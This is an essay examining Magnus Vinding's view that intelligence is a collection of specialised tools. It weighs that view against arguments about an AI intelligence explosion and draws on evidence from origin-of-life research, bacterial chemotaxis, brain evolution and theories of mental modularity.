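# Intelligence eliminativism: is intelligence anything more than a collection of tools?

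## What does intelligence eliminativism claim?

Intelligence eliminativism is the view that what people call intelligence is the product of many tools, with no special faculty behind them. A tool is anything that helps to reach a goal, such as a molecule, a brain structure, a hand, a word, or a machine. The view comes out of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), which is the main reason people care about it. If intelligence is one thing, engineers might build it, and a machine that had it might keep increasing its own intelligence faster than people could follow. If intelligence is a mixed collection of parts, each with its own limits, that scenario is harder to defend. The writer Magnus Vinding coined the label, which does not refer to an established school.

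Intelligence eliminativism dates from 2017. Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, two researchers interested in how to reduce suffering, had published a conversation about the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." In *Tool use and intelligence*, Baumann found the framing confused because people beat lions with weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution. Gloor answered that a lion could do nothing with a weapon, and that differences in intelligence matter more in a world full of tools. He also mentioned Vinding, who was not part of the conversation, as someone who thinks innate differences in intelligence matter little because humans owe their achievements to tools.

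Vinding replied that July in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*. He agreed about the tools and added that cognitive abilities are tools too, so "it's tools all the way down". For example, he wrote, "RNA is a tool, which has built another tool, DNA," and DNA, "among other things, has built many different brain structures, which are all tools." He tentatively suggested that he "could even be considered" an intelligence eliminativist, because he saw "just a bunch of hacks" and no "special intelligence thing". He proposed the name "intelligence reification" for the opposite view, which treats intelligence as a single real thing, and he thought this view was the root of many worries about a sudden take-off in AI.

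He did not accept Gloor's statement about innate differences. He asked for a quotation, and wrote that differences in IQ are "clearly consequential in many contexts". He thought an IQ score provides a lot of information about a person's cognitive abilities but doesn't measure all of them. He compared it to a country's GDP, a single number that predicts a great deal but depends on many separate things.

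### Denying a thing and taking it apart

In philosophy, an eliminativist about something denies that it exists. The best-known case concerns beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want is a theory, and a poor one. He argued that it doesn't explain why people dream or how learning works, and that the theories most like it, folk physics and folk biology, turned out to be badly wrong. On this view, a mature science of the brain will include nothing that corresponds to beliefs, so beliefs don't exist.

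Denying that something exists is different from explaining what it consists of. Physicists still talk about heat after finding that it is the motion of molecules, but chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things had supposedly given off, after finding that burning things take up oxygen. Early eliminativists about the mind sometimes claimed both that there are no mental states and that mental states are really brain states. William Lycan and George Pappas pointed out in 1972 that a philosopher has to choose. Either the term "mental state" refers to nothing, or it refers to something that science can describe in finer terms, in which case the philosopher is an ordinary reductionist.

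In his reply, Vinding both reduces intelligence to tools and denies that it exists as a separate thing. He says that what we call intelligence is the product of many tools, which implies that it is real and has parts. He also says that there is no special intelligence thing. These claims are consistent only if they are about different objects, and this seems the sensible way to read him. On this reading, people do have the abilities to solve equations, find their way home and learn languages, and tools explain how. Vinding denies that there is an extra faculty, beyond the tools, that would explain all these abilities at once. The comparison with GDP supports this reading, since nobody thinks GDP is a myth just because it adds up millions of transactions.

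He also remarked that he "would delete the word" in one of Gloor's sentences and speak of the ability to achieve goals instead. A person can propose this change in vocabulary without denying that anything exists. The encyclopedia gives the example of weeds, which are real plants even though botanists have no use for the category. According to the encyclopedia, someone who gives up a category for this kind of reason is not strictly an eliminativist. The label therefore fits Vinding's view of the supposed faculty, but only loosely fits the rest of his position.

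### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vinding attributes much of the confusion about AI to two meanings of the word "intelligence", which *Two Contrasting Models of Intelligence and Future Growth* (Vinding, 2022) calls Intelligence 1 and Intelligence 2. Intelligence 1 is individual cognitive ability, or what one mind or program can do by thinking. This is the everyday sense, associated with IQ. Intelligence 2 is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals by any means, including bodies, culture and machines. Vinding adapted it from broad definitions such as that of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The labels "cognitive ability" and "goal-achieving ability" are easier to keep apart than the numbers.

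Both sides agree that cognitive ability is part of the ability to achieve goals, but they disagree about how large a part. Putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes more than thought. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster, and power stations would produce no more energy. Cleverer people might well improve the machines sooner, but most machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double it a couple of times at most. Building more machines would also take energy and other machines. The example is convincing about the first morning but less so about the following decades, because the cleverer population would presumably also invent things that nobody has thought of,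 and efficiency is only one of the ways in which technology improves.

Vinding argues that writers on AI shift from one sense to the other. His 2018 essay responds paragraph by paragraph to Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), which contains an example. Gloor first defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He then describes programs that have mastered Atari games and Go, and reasons that humans are probably not maximally intelligent, so AI may surpass our level soon after reaching it. Vinding objects that the definition concerns the ability to achieve goals, while the claim about levels seems to concern cognitive ability. In the sense Gloor defined, the human level already includes aircraft, power stations and all existing software, so a program could out-think every individual person without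 reaching that level. Vinding likens the shift to a "motte and bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and returns to the bold one afterwards.

This could be a fallacy or a disagreement. Gloor knew about the ambiguity. In the 2017 conversation, he separated innate differences in "cognitive algorithms" from the difference they make after a lifetime of learning and using tools. Baumann suggested keeping "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and using "power" for the ability to reach goals. A commenter on Vinding's 2022 post discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In the commenter's paraphrase, Yudkowsky fears a superintelligent algorithm with at least a little ability to influence the world. That phrase would make no sense if "superintelligent" already meant a superior power to reach goals. But the commenter also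 offered a charitable reading, in which Yudkowsky measures intelligence by the goals an agent can reach and is so confident that great cognitive ability will suffice for reaching them that he often sees no need to separate the two.

Read that way, the slide between senses skips the premise that enough cognitive ability brings the rest with it. The premise may be false, but pointing out that a word has two senses does not show that it is. Vinding's charge is strongest against writers who leave the premise unstated, and he is not the only one to have made it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Nick Bostrom's influential book about the risks of AI, counts three conceptions of intelligence there and considers this the book's biggest problem.

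### Four claims

Vinding's remarks run together at least four claims, which need names because a reader can accept or reject them one at a time.

- The parts claim: no single mechanism explains performance across different tasks.
- The boundary claim: goal-achieving ability depends largely on things other than cognitive ability.
- The word claim: people should replace "intelligence" with more exact terms.
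- The forecast claim: a sudden intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capabilities grow very fast, is unlikely because many tools must improve together.

Vinding holds all four claims, but other people have held them in other combinations. The psychologist Arthur Jensen (1994) wanted his colleagues to drop "intelligence" at once as a "phlogistonlike term", because nearly a century of trying had produced no agreed definition. Yet Jensen was a leading defender of the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests, and he took it to reflect something real in people. He therefore accepted the word claim but was far from accepting the parts claim. Baumann thought that human intelligence is probably "a collection of modules" (a module being a part of a mind specialised for one kind of task), but was content to go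 on using the word. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject the idea that AI systems move up a single line, but they keep the notion of general intelligence.

The boundary claim does not depend on any view of how the mind works. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The Intelligence Explosion Revisited*, distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technological artifacts. This is close to Vinding's distinction, and it would hold even if every human brain ran on one all-purpose learning mechanism. Conversely, someone might think that the mind is a collection of specialised modules and that these modules alone account for nearly everything humans have done.

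On the forecast claim, Vinding (2020) argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can. Philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* by questioning assumptions about growth, without relying on the parts claim. The many-tools picture does not imply this conclusion either. Vinding notes that economist Robin Hanson and engineer Eric Drexler expect progress to come from a whole economy of AI systems and still think explosive growth is quite likely.

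The closest academic parallel to this debate is the contrast between realists and pluralists in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025). Realists hold that one universal computational process makes up intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. The paper describes a spectrum that allows for mixed positions. For example, a researcher may believe in the universal process but still test systems one domain at a time because no universal measure is practical yet. The paper notes in a footnote that "intelligence is real" and "intelligence is one thing" are separable commitments, which it combines only because they usually occur together in AI research.

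Vinding is not quite a pluralist in Oldenburg and colleagues' sense, because he agrees with pluralists about mechanisms but is closer to realists about measurement. Their pluralist thinks that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless. Vinding makes such comparisons freely, and even suggests that global GDP is a better measure of a randomly chosen person's ability to reach goals than that person's IQ. His Intelligence 2 is also modelled on Legg and Hutter's definition, which Oldenburg and colleagues give as an example of realist thinking because it adds up performance in all environments into one figure.

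Different evidence would count against each claim. The parts claim would be undermined if researchers found one mechanism used in many unrelated tasks, so that strengthening it improved performance on all of them and injuring it harmed performance on all of them. The clearest case would be a general learner, a single mechanism that can acquire skills in many unrelated domains. Correlated test scores are not enough. Baumann's conversation with Gloor includes Hanson's remark that most mental tasks draw on many modules, so a common factor would appear in the scores even if the modules varied independently.

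Evidence against the boundary claim would be cases in which extra cognitive ability brought large gains across many kinds of goals while bodies, machines and institutions stayed the same. Gloor offered the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose intellectual accomplishments were beyond the reach of an average brain. Vinding agreed that von Neumann was a genius but disputed the inference. He thought von Neumann, who reportedly saw no reason to wait until tomorrow to bomb the enemy, would have been a poor choice for anyone seeking world domination. The example is weaker than it first looks because success in mathematics is little evidence of success across a wide range of goals, but it does show that tools alone don't explain differences in what people achieve. Comparing species is a larger test. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) grants that humans outperform chimpanzees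 on many cognitive tasks but attributes much of today's gap to language and accumulated technology.

The forecast claim is the easiest to refute in principle, because an intelligence explosion would refute it. Even without an explosion, the claim would become less plausible if AI sped up the improvement of AI year after year while chip production and energy supply grew at their usual pace. The word claim is a recommendation, so drawbacks to following it would count against it. If scientists switched to finer terms and could no longer make predictions that the coarse term had allowed, they would have a reason to switch back. The predictive success of IQ is some evidence of this kind, though it supports keeping "IQ" more than keeping "intelligence".

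### If everything is a tool

A critic may object that the thesis is empty. If RNA, hands, words and brain structures are all tools, then anything discovered behind intelligent behaviour will also be a tool by definition, and "intelligence is the product of tools" rules nothing out. Vinding leaves himself open to this objection when he writes that he fails to see in what sense cognitive abilities are not tools. Oldenburg and colleagues raise a similar objection to pluralism. If every cognitive strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word becomes "analytically vacuous". They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous an agent is to others or how efficient it is in its environment. The word "tool" has the same problem, because it covers too much to explain anything.

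As a complaint about the slogan this is correct. Imagine two brains. One has a single learning mechanism, which picks up chess, grammar and navigation alike from experience. The other has several hundred mechanisms, each good at one job and useless at the rest. Both are tools all the way down, because an all-purpose learning mechanism helps its owner to reach goals just as a hand does. But the parts claim is true of the second brain and false of the first. It gives the thesis its content, and the content is a denial: among all the tools, there is no single one that accounts for performance across the board. (The boundary claim escapes the objection too, since it is about proportions, and proportions can come out differently.)

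Counting mechanisms is difficult because the count depends on how finely we describe the brain. The all-purpose mechanism in the first brain consists of neurons, which consist of molecules, so nothing is a single mechanism on a fine enough description, while the whole brain is one on a coarse enough description. Vinding's 2017 reply contains no rule for choosing between descriptions, and without one, the parts claim could be made true or false just by changing the description. A workable rule would be to count a mechanism as single, however many pieces it has, if the same pieces working in the same way serve unrelated tasks, and to count many tools if different tasks use different pieces. Under that rule, the parts claim can also be true to a degree, because a brain or a program could have some machinery that serves almost every task and much more that serves only one.

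## How could simple tools build up to a brain?

Vinding's example of tools building tools runs from RNA to DNA to the structures of the brain, a span of about four billion years. Vinding thinks the pattern is general, and describes progress as "countless little specialized steps and cogs" at every level from cells to civilisation. Biologists would correct parts of the sequence. Even a corrected version might not support the claim that intelligence is just a collection of specialised tools, because a long series of specialised steps could produce a mechanism that is not specialised.

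### RNA, proteins and DNA

In living cells, DNA stores hereditary information as a sequence of four chemical units. The cell copies stretches of DNA into RNA, a close chemical relative. Ribosomes then join amino acids into proteins in the order the RNA specifies. Proteins carry out most of the cell's functions, and many are catalysts, which speed up chemical reactions without being used up. The origin of life is puzzling because cells need proteins to copy DNA and need DNA to make the right proteins. According to the RNA world hypothesis, RNA once did the jobs of both DNA and proteins. It can store a sequence, as DNA does, and some RNA molecules, known as ribozymes, are catalysts.

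The best evidence for the RNA world hypothesis is the ribosome, because the part that joins amino acids is made of RNA. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, grades each step of the hypothesis. He rates the evidence that RNA came before genetically encoded proteins as very strong, and the evidence that early chemistry could produce RNA as strong. He rates explanations of why life settled on RNA, and of how RNA came to make proteins, as only weak. Higgs advocates the hypothesis and says the grades are personal, so his low grades are more informative than his high ones.

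Some researchers reject more of this account. According to *The Place of RNA in the Origin and Early Evolution*, no evidence supports the idea that RNA once carried inheritance, since no known cell has an RNA chromosome. This objection is weak, because we would expect to find no such cells if DNA had replaced RNA in all of them, and some viruses still have RNA genomes. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* explores a rival starting point, a network of molecules that catalyse one another's formation. The network reproduces as a whole, even though no molecule in it copies itself.

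Nobody has yet made an RNA molecule that keeps itself going by copying itself, but a recent one comes closer than earlier attempts. For *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (2026), Gianni, Kwok and colleagues searched trillions of short random RNA sequences for ones that could copy RNA. To copy itself, an RNA enzyme, or ribozyme, has to build a complementary strand, like a photographic negative, and then use that negative to build a new copy of itself. Earlier ribozymes of this kind were 150 to 300 units long and could make neither strand. After 18 rounds of selection and some trimming, the researchers had one of 45 units, QT45, that can make both. It does so in separate reactions, in ice at −7 °C, with a yield of about 0.2 percent after 72 days, and it needs one ready-made piece of six units to complete the second step. Only about one in nine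 of the full-length negatives was free of errors. Gianni and colleagues estimate that at this accuracy working copies would make up less than 0.5 percent of a population.

If RNA did come first, it both stored information and catalysed reactions, and the more specialized DNA and proteins later took over most of this work. Proteins are much better catalysts than RNA. *Driving forces in the origins of life* gives the example of a protein that cuts RNA 100,000 times better than a well-known ribozyme does, and *The RNA world hypothesis* accepts an overall estimate of a million times. The usual explanation is that proteins are built from about twenty chemically varied amino acids, while RNA has only four rather similar units. DNA lacks a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) that RNA has on each of its sugars, which makes DNA a more stable store of information but a poorer catalyst, as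 *The XNA alphabet* explains.

RNA probably did not build DNA directly, although Vinding says it did. All life makes the building blocks of DNA from those of RNA, which suggests that RNA is older. But Poole, Horinouchi and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA* that the enzymes responsible use free radicals, which break RNA apart. A ribozyme, an enzyme made of RNA, probably could not have done this job, so many biologists think that RNA built proteins and that proteins then built DNA. Poole and colleagues explore an earlier origin for DNA, through a simpler reaction that ribozymes might have managed, although in living cells that reaction is only known to run in the opposite direction. A direct route also has some laboratory support. *A reverse transcriptase ribozyme* describes an RNA molecule that assembles DNA from an RNA template, though it works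 poorly with many sequences. The order makes little difference to Vinding's point, since proteins are tools too.

There is better evidence for the later steps. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas reviews a standard list of eight major evolutionary transitions in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence. He calls the first three, from loose replicating molecules to the genetic code, "necessarily speculative". For the other five, biologists can still compare living things with and without the change, such as organisms whose cells have nuclei and bacteria, whose cells do not.

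### Self-copying programs from random code

Computer experiments offer another way to study how copying could begin without a designer. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program, and separated the halves again. The programs could write to the memory that held their code, so one could overwrite the other. The researchers never scored or rewarded programs, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. The result depended on the language. People can write self-copying programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, but none arose by itself in the experiments.

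Some of the same researchers have since found evidence against seeing this as simple parts combining into more and more complex ones. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests directly whether a program copies itself, which let them distinguish a self-copier's first appearance from its spread. When programs interacted in pairs, the first self-copier appeared after an average of 5 million programs tested. Drawing completely random programs took 29 million, but adjusting the draw so that about half the bytes were working instructions reduced this to 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced it to 94,000. When the researchers limited how far the system could build new strings out of previously combined pieces, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

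In this system, the first self-copier arises by chance, and interaction between programs matters mainly afterwards. This is good evidence that copying needs no special ingredient, but it does little to show that tools build tools. The researchers also supplied a language with a copy instruction, in which the core of a copying program can be as short as four bytes. The slow progress with ribozymes suggests that early chemistry had nothing so convenient.

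### Control over genes

A cell that followed all its genetic instructions at once would waste most of its resources. Gene regulation controls which genes a cell reads and when. The French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out the classic case around 1960, in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *E. coli* can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but the enzymes for this take a lot of resources to make. Without lactose, a protein binds to the DNA next to the genes for these enzymes and blocks the machinery that reads them. When lactose arrives, the cell converts a little of it into a molecule that binds to the protein and makes it fall off the DNA, and the cell starts producing the enzymes. In animals, many such switches acting together let a single genome produce neurons, muscle and liver.

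The drawback of switching on genes is that it is slow. According to *Probing chemotaxis activity in Escherichia coli using fluorescent protein fusions*, engineered bacteria that switch on a gene to indicate that a chemical is present take half an hour to a few hours to give a usable signal. Bacteria can change how they swim within milliseconds to seconds, because this only involves modifying proteins they already have.

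### How a bacterium finds food

Chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, is one of the best-understood behaviours in biology. *E. coli* is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating six to eight corkscrew-shaped filaments. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell "tumbles" on the spot. A run typically lasts about 1 second and covers about 35 micrometres, while a tumble lasts about 0.1 seconds (Othmer, Xin and Xue, 2013, *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*). In a thin liquid, a tumble turns the cell by an average of 68 degrees, in a direction unrelated to where the food is. The cell steers only by changing how often it tumbles. It tumbles less when conditions are improving, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it.

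The cell therefore has to detect whether conditions are improving. It compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago because, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* notes, it is too small to compare concentrations across its body while swimming.

Suppose the cell swims into water containing more aspartate, an amino acid that attracts it. Aspartate binds to a receptor called Tar, which spans the cell's inner membrane. This changes the receptor's shape, which slows down CheA, an enzyme at its inner end. CheA normally passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate attached drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. When CheA slows down, less CheY gets phosphate, and another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate already attached. The cell therefore tumbles less and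 keeps going.

The cell also has a chemical memory, without which it would keep swimming straight in rich surroundings and could not detect further improvement. An enzyme called CheR steadily adds methyl groups (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) to the receptors, and each one makes CheA more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them, but it works much faster when CheA has given it a phosphate. So when aspartate slows CheA, CheB slows too, methyl groups accumulate, and CheA returns to its usual activity even though the aspartate is still there. The number of methyl groups records recent conditions, and the motors respond to the difference between that record and what the receptors are binding now.

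The cell's motors begin to respond 0.2 seconds after a brief, modest rise in an attractant. The response peaks at 0.4 seconds, falls below the normal level at 1 second and is over by about 4 seconds. In effect, the cell compares the attractant level over the last second with the level over the three seconds before that. Othmer and colleagues report that cells react when the share of occupied aspartate receptors changes by as little as 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and can respond to aspartate concentrations spanning five orders of magnitude.

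Chemotaxis has some features of intelligence, since the cell takes in information, remembers it briefly and uses it to get something it needs. Continuing a run because the last second was better than the previous three even amounts to a crude prediction. Chemists can describe every step of this process, but explaining it doesn't show that it isn't intelligent. The cell's narrow range is a better reason not to call it intelligent. Its circuit contains nothing that would let it learn during its life that an unfamiliar molecule signals food. Under a definition that requires success in a wide range of environments, like Legg and Hutter's, chemotaxis counts as very little intelligence.

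Yet the circuit is less specialised than it looks, because *E. coli* has five types of receptor that all act on the same CheA and CheY. Between them, they respond to amino acids, sugars, fragments of protein and oxygen. The rarer types can't guide the cell when they are the only ones present, but they work well alongside the common ones. The bacterium therefore has one mechanism, with several inputs, for moving towards whatever is good for it. The tasks are related, so this is not a general learner, but it shows that evolution can produce shared machinery even in a single cell.

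### Neurons and the tinkerer

Drifting molecules carry signals fast enough inside a bacterium, but the time they need grows with the square of the distance. If the protein CheY takes roughly a tenth of a second to cross a cell, a similar molecule would need about eight years to drift ten centimetres. A nerve impulse covers that distance in a tenth of a second, even in a slow fibre. Neurons also deliver signals to particular cells instead of spreading them everywhere.

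Most of the parts of a neuron evolved before neurons did. Bacteria have ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a membrane and so make electrical signals possible. Sponges have no neurons, but they have many of the genes whose proteins form the receiving side of a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Biologists are confident that neurons inherited these parts, but they still disagree about whether neurons evolved once or twice, because the nervous system of comb jellies is so unlike that of other animals.

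Jacob gave the best-known description of this kind of reuse in his 1977 essay *Evolution and Tinkering*. He compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something useful out of whatever is lying around, without the plan or the specially chosen materials and tools that an engineer would have. His example was the lung. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. Fish with a larger absorbing surface did better, and over many generations pouches in the gullet enlarged into lungs. Human embryos support this account, since their lungs begin as a bud on the front part of the gut.

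Jacob applied the same idea to the brain, and there he was less successful. He thought that evolution had added the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet, on top of an older emotional brain, like a jet engine on a horse-drawn cart. Neuroscientists have since abandoned this picture. All vertebrates have a forebrain, a midbrain and a hindbrain, and evolution mostly enlarged, divided and rewired these regions. Gene regulation had a large part in this. For example, Hox genes, which set the position of body parts in flies, also help to divide up the hindbrain of a mouse. The tinkering was real, but it altered the old parts as well as adding new ones, so a brain's history is not a simple stack of tools. (How specialised its regions are today is a separate matter.)

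### Intelligence at every level

Vinding sees no intelligence apart from the parts, but other biologists have concluded from the same facts that every part has a little intelligence. In Scientific American's *New Clues about the Origins of Biological Intelligence*, the developmental biologist Michael Levin and the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste define intelligence as "a purposeful response to available information, often anticipating the future". They find it in single cells, viruses, fragments of RNA and even motor proteins.

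Levin and Yuste explain in three steps how intelligence grows. First, living things consist of modules, which pursue local goals fairly independently, as the liver does when it controls nutrients in the blood. Second, modules combine into larger modules, which combine in turn. Third, each module has a few elements that can activate the whole module, so evolution can reuse it without rebuilding it. They cite an experiment in which activating as few as two neurons in a mouse's brain triggered a visual perception and the behaviour that went with it. They also cite work in which a simple electrical pattern caused cells on a tadpole's gut to build an eye.

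These results support the third step, that a small trigger can set off a complex module, but they don't show that the modules are intelligent. A light switch also sets off a complex system. A thermostat responds to information in a way that serves a purpose, so it is hard to say what this definition would exclude, and "tool" has the same problem in Vinding's version. *E. coli* clearly meets the definition, but a motor protein that walks along a fibre whenever it has fuel is a much less convincing case. The two sides hardly disagree about mechanisms, since both describe specialised parts that combine into larger ones. Levin and Yuste's account is more useful than the slogan about tools because it includes a testable claim about how the parts combine.

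### What the history can prove

The history does show that nobody needs to suppose an outside ingredient. This conclusion is more certain than the RNA world hypothesis. If that hypothesis were false, biologists would have to rethink how the first cells arose, but evolution would still have led from cells to brains by modifying and reusing inherited parts.

Vinding's sequence does not show that the finished brain must be a collection of hacks, though he may have intended it only as an illustration. A mechanism's origin does not determine how general it is. Blind evolution produced the ribosome, for example, which can build almost any protein from the right instructions, including proteins that biologists have only just designed.

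The vertebrate immune system comes closer to learning. Certain white blood cells shuffle pieces of their genes at random, so each makes a different receptor. The cells whose receptors fit an invader then multiply. The same procedure works against viruses, bacteria and artificial chemicals that none of the animal's ancestors ever met. The enzyme that cuts the genes appears to descend from a "jumping gene", a stretch of DNA that moved itself around the genome. This is a clear case of tinkering, and it produced a general method for recognising unfamiliar molecules. The method is general only within that domain and can't learn chess or grammar, but it refutes the idea that tinkering produces only narrow solutions.

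Computers also show that simple parts can make up a general mechanism. Each switch in a computer does one trivial thing, but together the switches can run any program that fits in memory. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, Agüera y Arcas regards the change from special-purpose to general-purpose machines in the 1940s as the decisive moment in computing. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, he describes how the mathematician John von Neumann based his design for a self-copying machine on Alan Turing's universal machine, and compares the way the self-copying machine follows instructions to the way DNA works. But engineers planned their computers, so the example doesn't show whether evolution would ever put simple parts together like that.

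A more modest argument would be that tinkering makes specialised solutions more likely, because selection favours whatever helps now and a mechanism for one job often takes fewer resources than one that could learn many. This argument has some merit, but other facts about the brain's origins count against it. Genes change slowly, so animals whose surroundings change within a lifetime benefit from being able to learn. Genes can also hold only so much information. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while a list of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, at about 36 bits each, would need around 600,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't specify each connection and has to rely on rules that apply repeatedly, with experience filling in much of the detail. Its size is compatible both with rules that produce one learning mechanism repeated many times and with rules that produce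 several hundred different ones.

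## Is the brain a set of specialised parts or one general learner?

Genes could build either kind of brain, so the evidence has to come from how people think and from the effects of injuring or rewiring a brain. Whether an adult brain has specialised parts is also a separate question from how it got them. Literate adults, for example, have a patch of cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) towards the back of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. People who lose it to a stroke can often still speak and write but struggle to read. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a part for reading to have evolved, so each reader's brain must develop this one through learning. Finding specialised parts therefore doesn't rule out a general learner that made them.

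### Agents, modules and a toolbox

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came close to Vinding's view thirty years earlier. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a huge number of simple processes, called agents, none of them intelligent. When a child builds a tower, an agent called Builder switches on one agent to choose a spot, another to add blocks, and a third to stop when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find, grasp and place each block. Minsky wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick", and that the power of intelligence comes from diversity, not from any single principle.

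Minsky also explained how such a mind could improve. If an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children usually say there is now more water. Minsky supposed that they have one agent that compares heights and another that compares widths, and that they usually go by height. In his account, older children keep both agents but gain a manager. When height and width conflict, the manager overrides both agents and uses a third, which stores the fact that nobody added any water. Minsky thought many important steps in mental growth consist of finding new ways to manage existing abilities. This is a good account of how unintelligent parts could produce intelligent behaviour, but it's hard to test because he gave no method for identifying which agents a person has.

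The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby made a more specific claim, known as massive modularity. They argued that evolution gave the mind many modules, each for a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell (2015) quotes and disputes their description of the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". One of their arguments is that nobody could learn certain things in a lifetime. For instance, children of close relatives are more likely to be ill, but people can't collect statistics on this before choosing a partner. If people avoid incest, natural selection probably supplied at least part of the aversion.

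Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. People must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, about three-quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cosmides found similar improvements with unfamiliar rules about who owes what to whom, and concluded that people have a module for detecting cheats. She, Tooby and colleagues later tested a brain-damaged man who solved 70 percent of problems about safety precautions but only 39 percent of problems about social exchange.

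The evidence is weaker than it looks. Dan Sperber and colleagues showed in 1995 that people also do well on rules that have nothing to do with cheating, if the wording draws attention to the case that would break the rule. Much of the effect may therefore come from how people understand the question. The evidence from the brain-damaged man is harder to dismiss, but it comes from only one patient.

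The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes more precise claims about smaller parts. He thinks people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, simple rules that work in some cases and fail in others. With one rule, "take-the-best", a person guesses which of two cities is larger by finding the most reliable clue that separates them, such as which one is a capital, and ignoring the rest. In 1999, Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 sets of data. Take-the-best was right in about 71 percent of new cases and regression in about 68 percent. Regression had fitted the original data better, but some of the patterns it fitted were due to chance.

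Gigerenzer's favourite example is catching a high ball. A player could in principle calculate where it will land from the wind and the ball's speed, direction and spin. The gaze heuristic is much simpler. The player looks at the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Suppose the ball is 30 metres above a fielder's eyes and 30 metres in front of her, so she looks up at 45 degrees. For simplicity, suppose also that it falls at a steady 15 metres per second while moving towards her at 10. It will come down in two seconds, 10 metres in front of where she is standing.

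If she stands still for a second, the ball will be 15 metres up and 20 metres away, and her angle of gaze will have dropped to about 37 degrees. A falling angle means the ball will land in front of her, so she should run forward. If she runs at 5 metres per second, the ball will be 15 metres up and 15 metres away after one second, and the angle will still be 45 degrees. After two seconds, the ball's height and its horizontal distance from her will both be zero. This works because, at a constant angle, her horizontal distance from the ball is always the same multiple of its height, so both reach zero together. A real ball speeds up as it falls, so she has to keep adjusting her pace, but she never needs to know where it will land.

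The rule fails while the ball is still rising, when the angle has to increase. Players seem to use a related rule at that stage, running so that the angle grows more and more slowly. Sailors can use the same geometry to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer while its bearing stays constant, the two are on course to collide, and the sailor should turn. One simple tool can therefore do several jobs, but someone with many such tools also needs a way to choose among them.

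### Which tool for which problem?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this a central objection to massive modularity, although he had done more than anyone to popularise modules. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception is modular. For example, if two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in different directions, one looks longer, even to someone who has measured both. The visual system doesn't have access to what the person knows. Fodor called this encapsulation and thought it was the most important feature of a module.

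He thought that deciding what to believe works differently, because anything a person knows might turn out to matter. Someone who finds a puddle on the kitchen floor may think about the plumbing, last night's rain, her son's habits and when the dog last had a bath. A module with access only to facts about plumbing can't compare these explanations. In science, too, a discovery in one field can count for or against a theory in a distant one.

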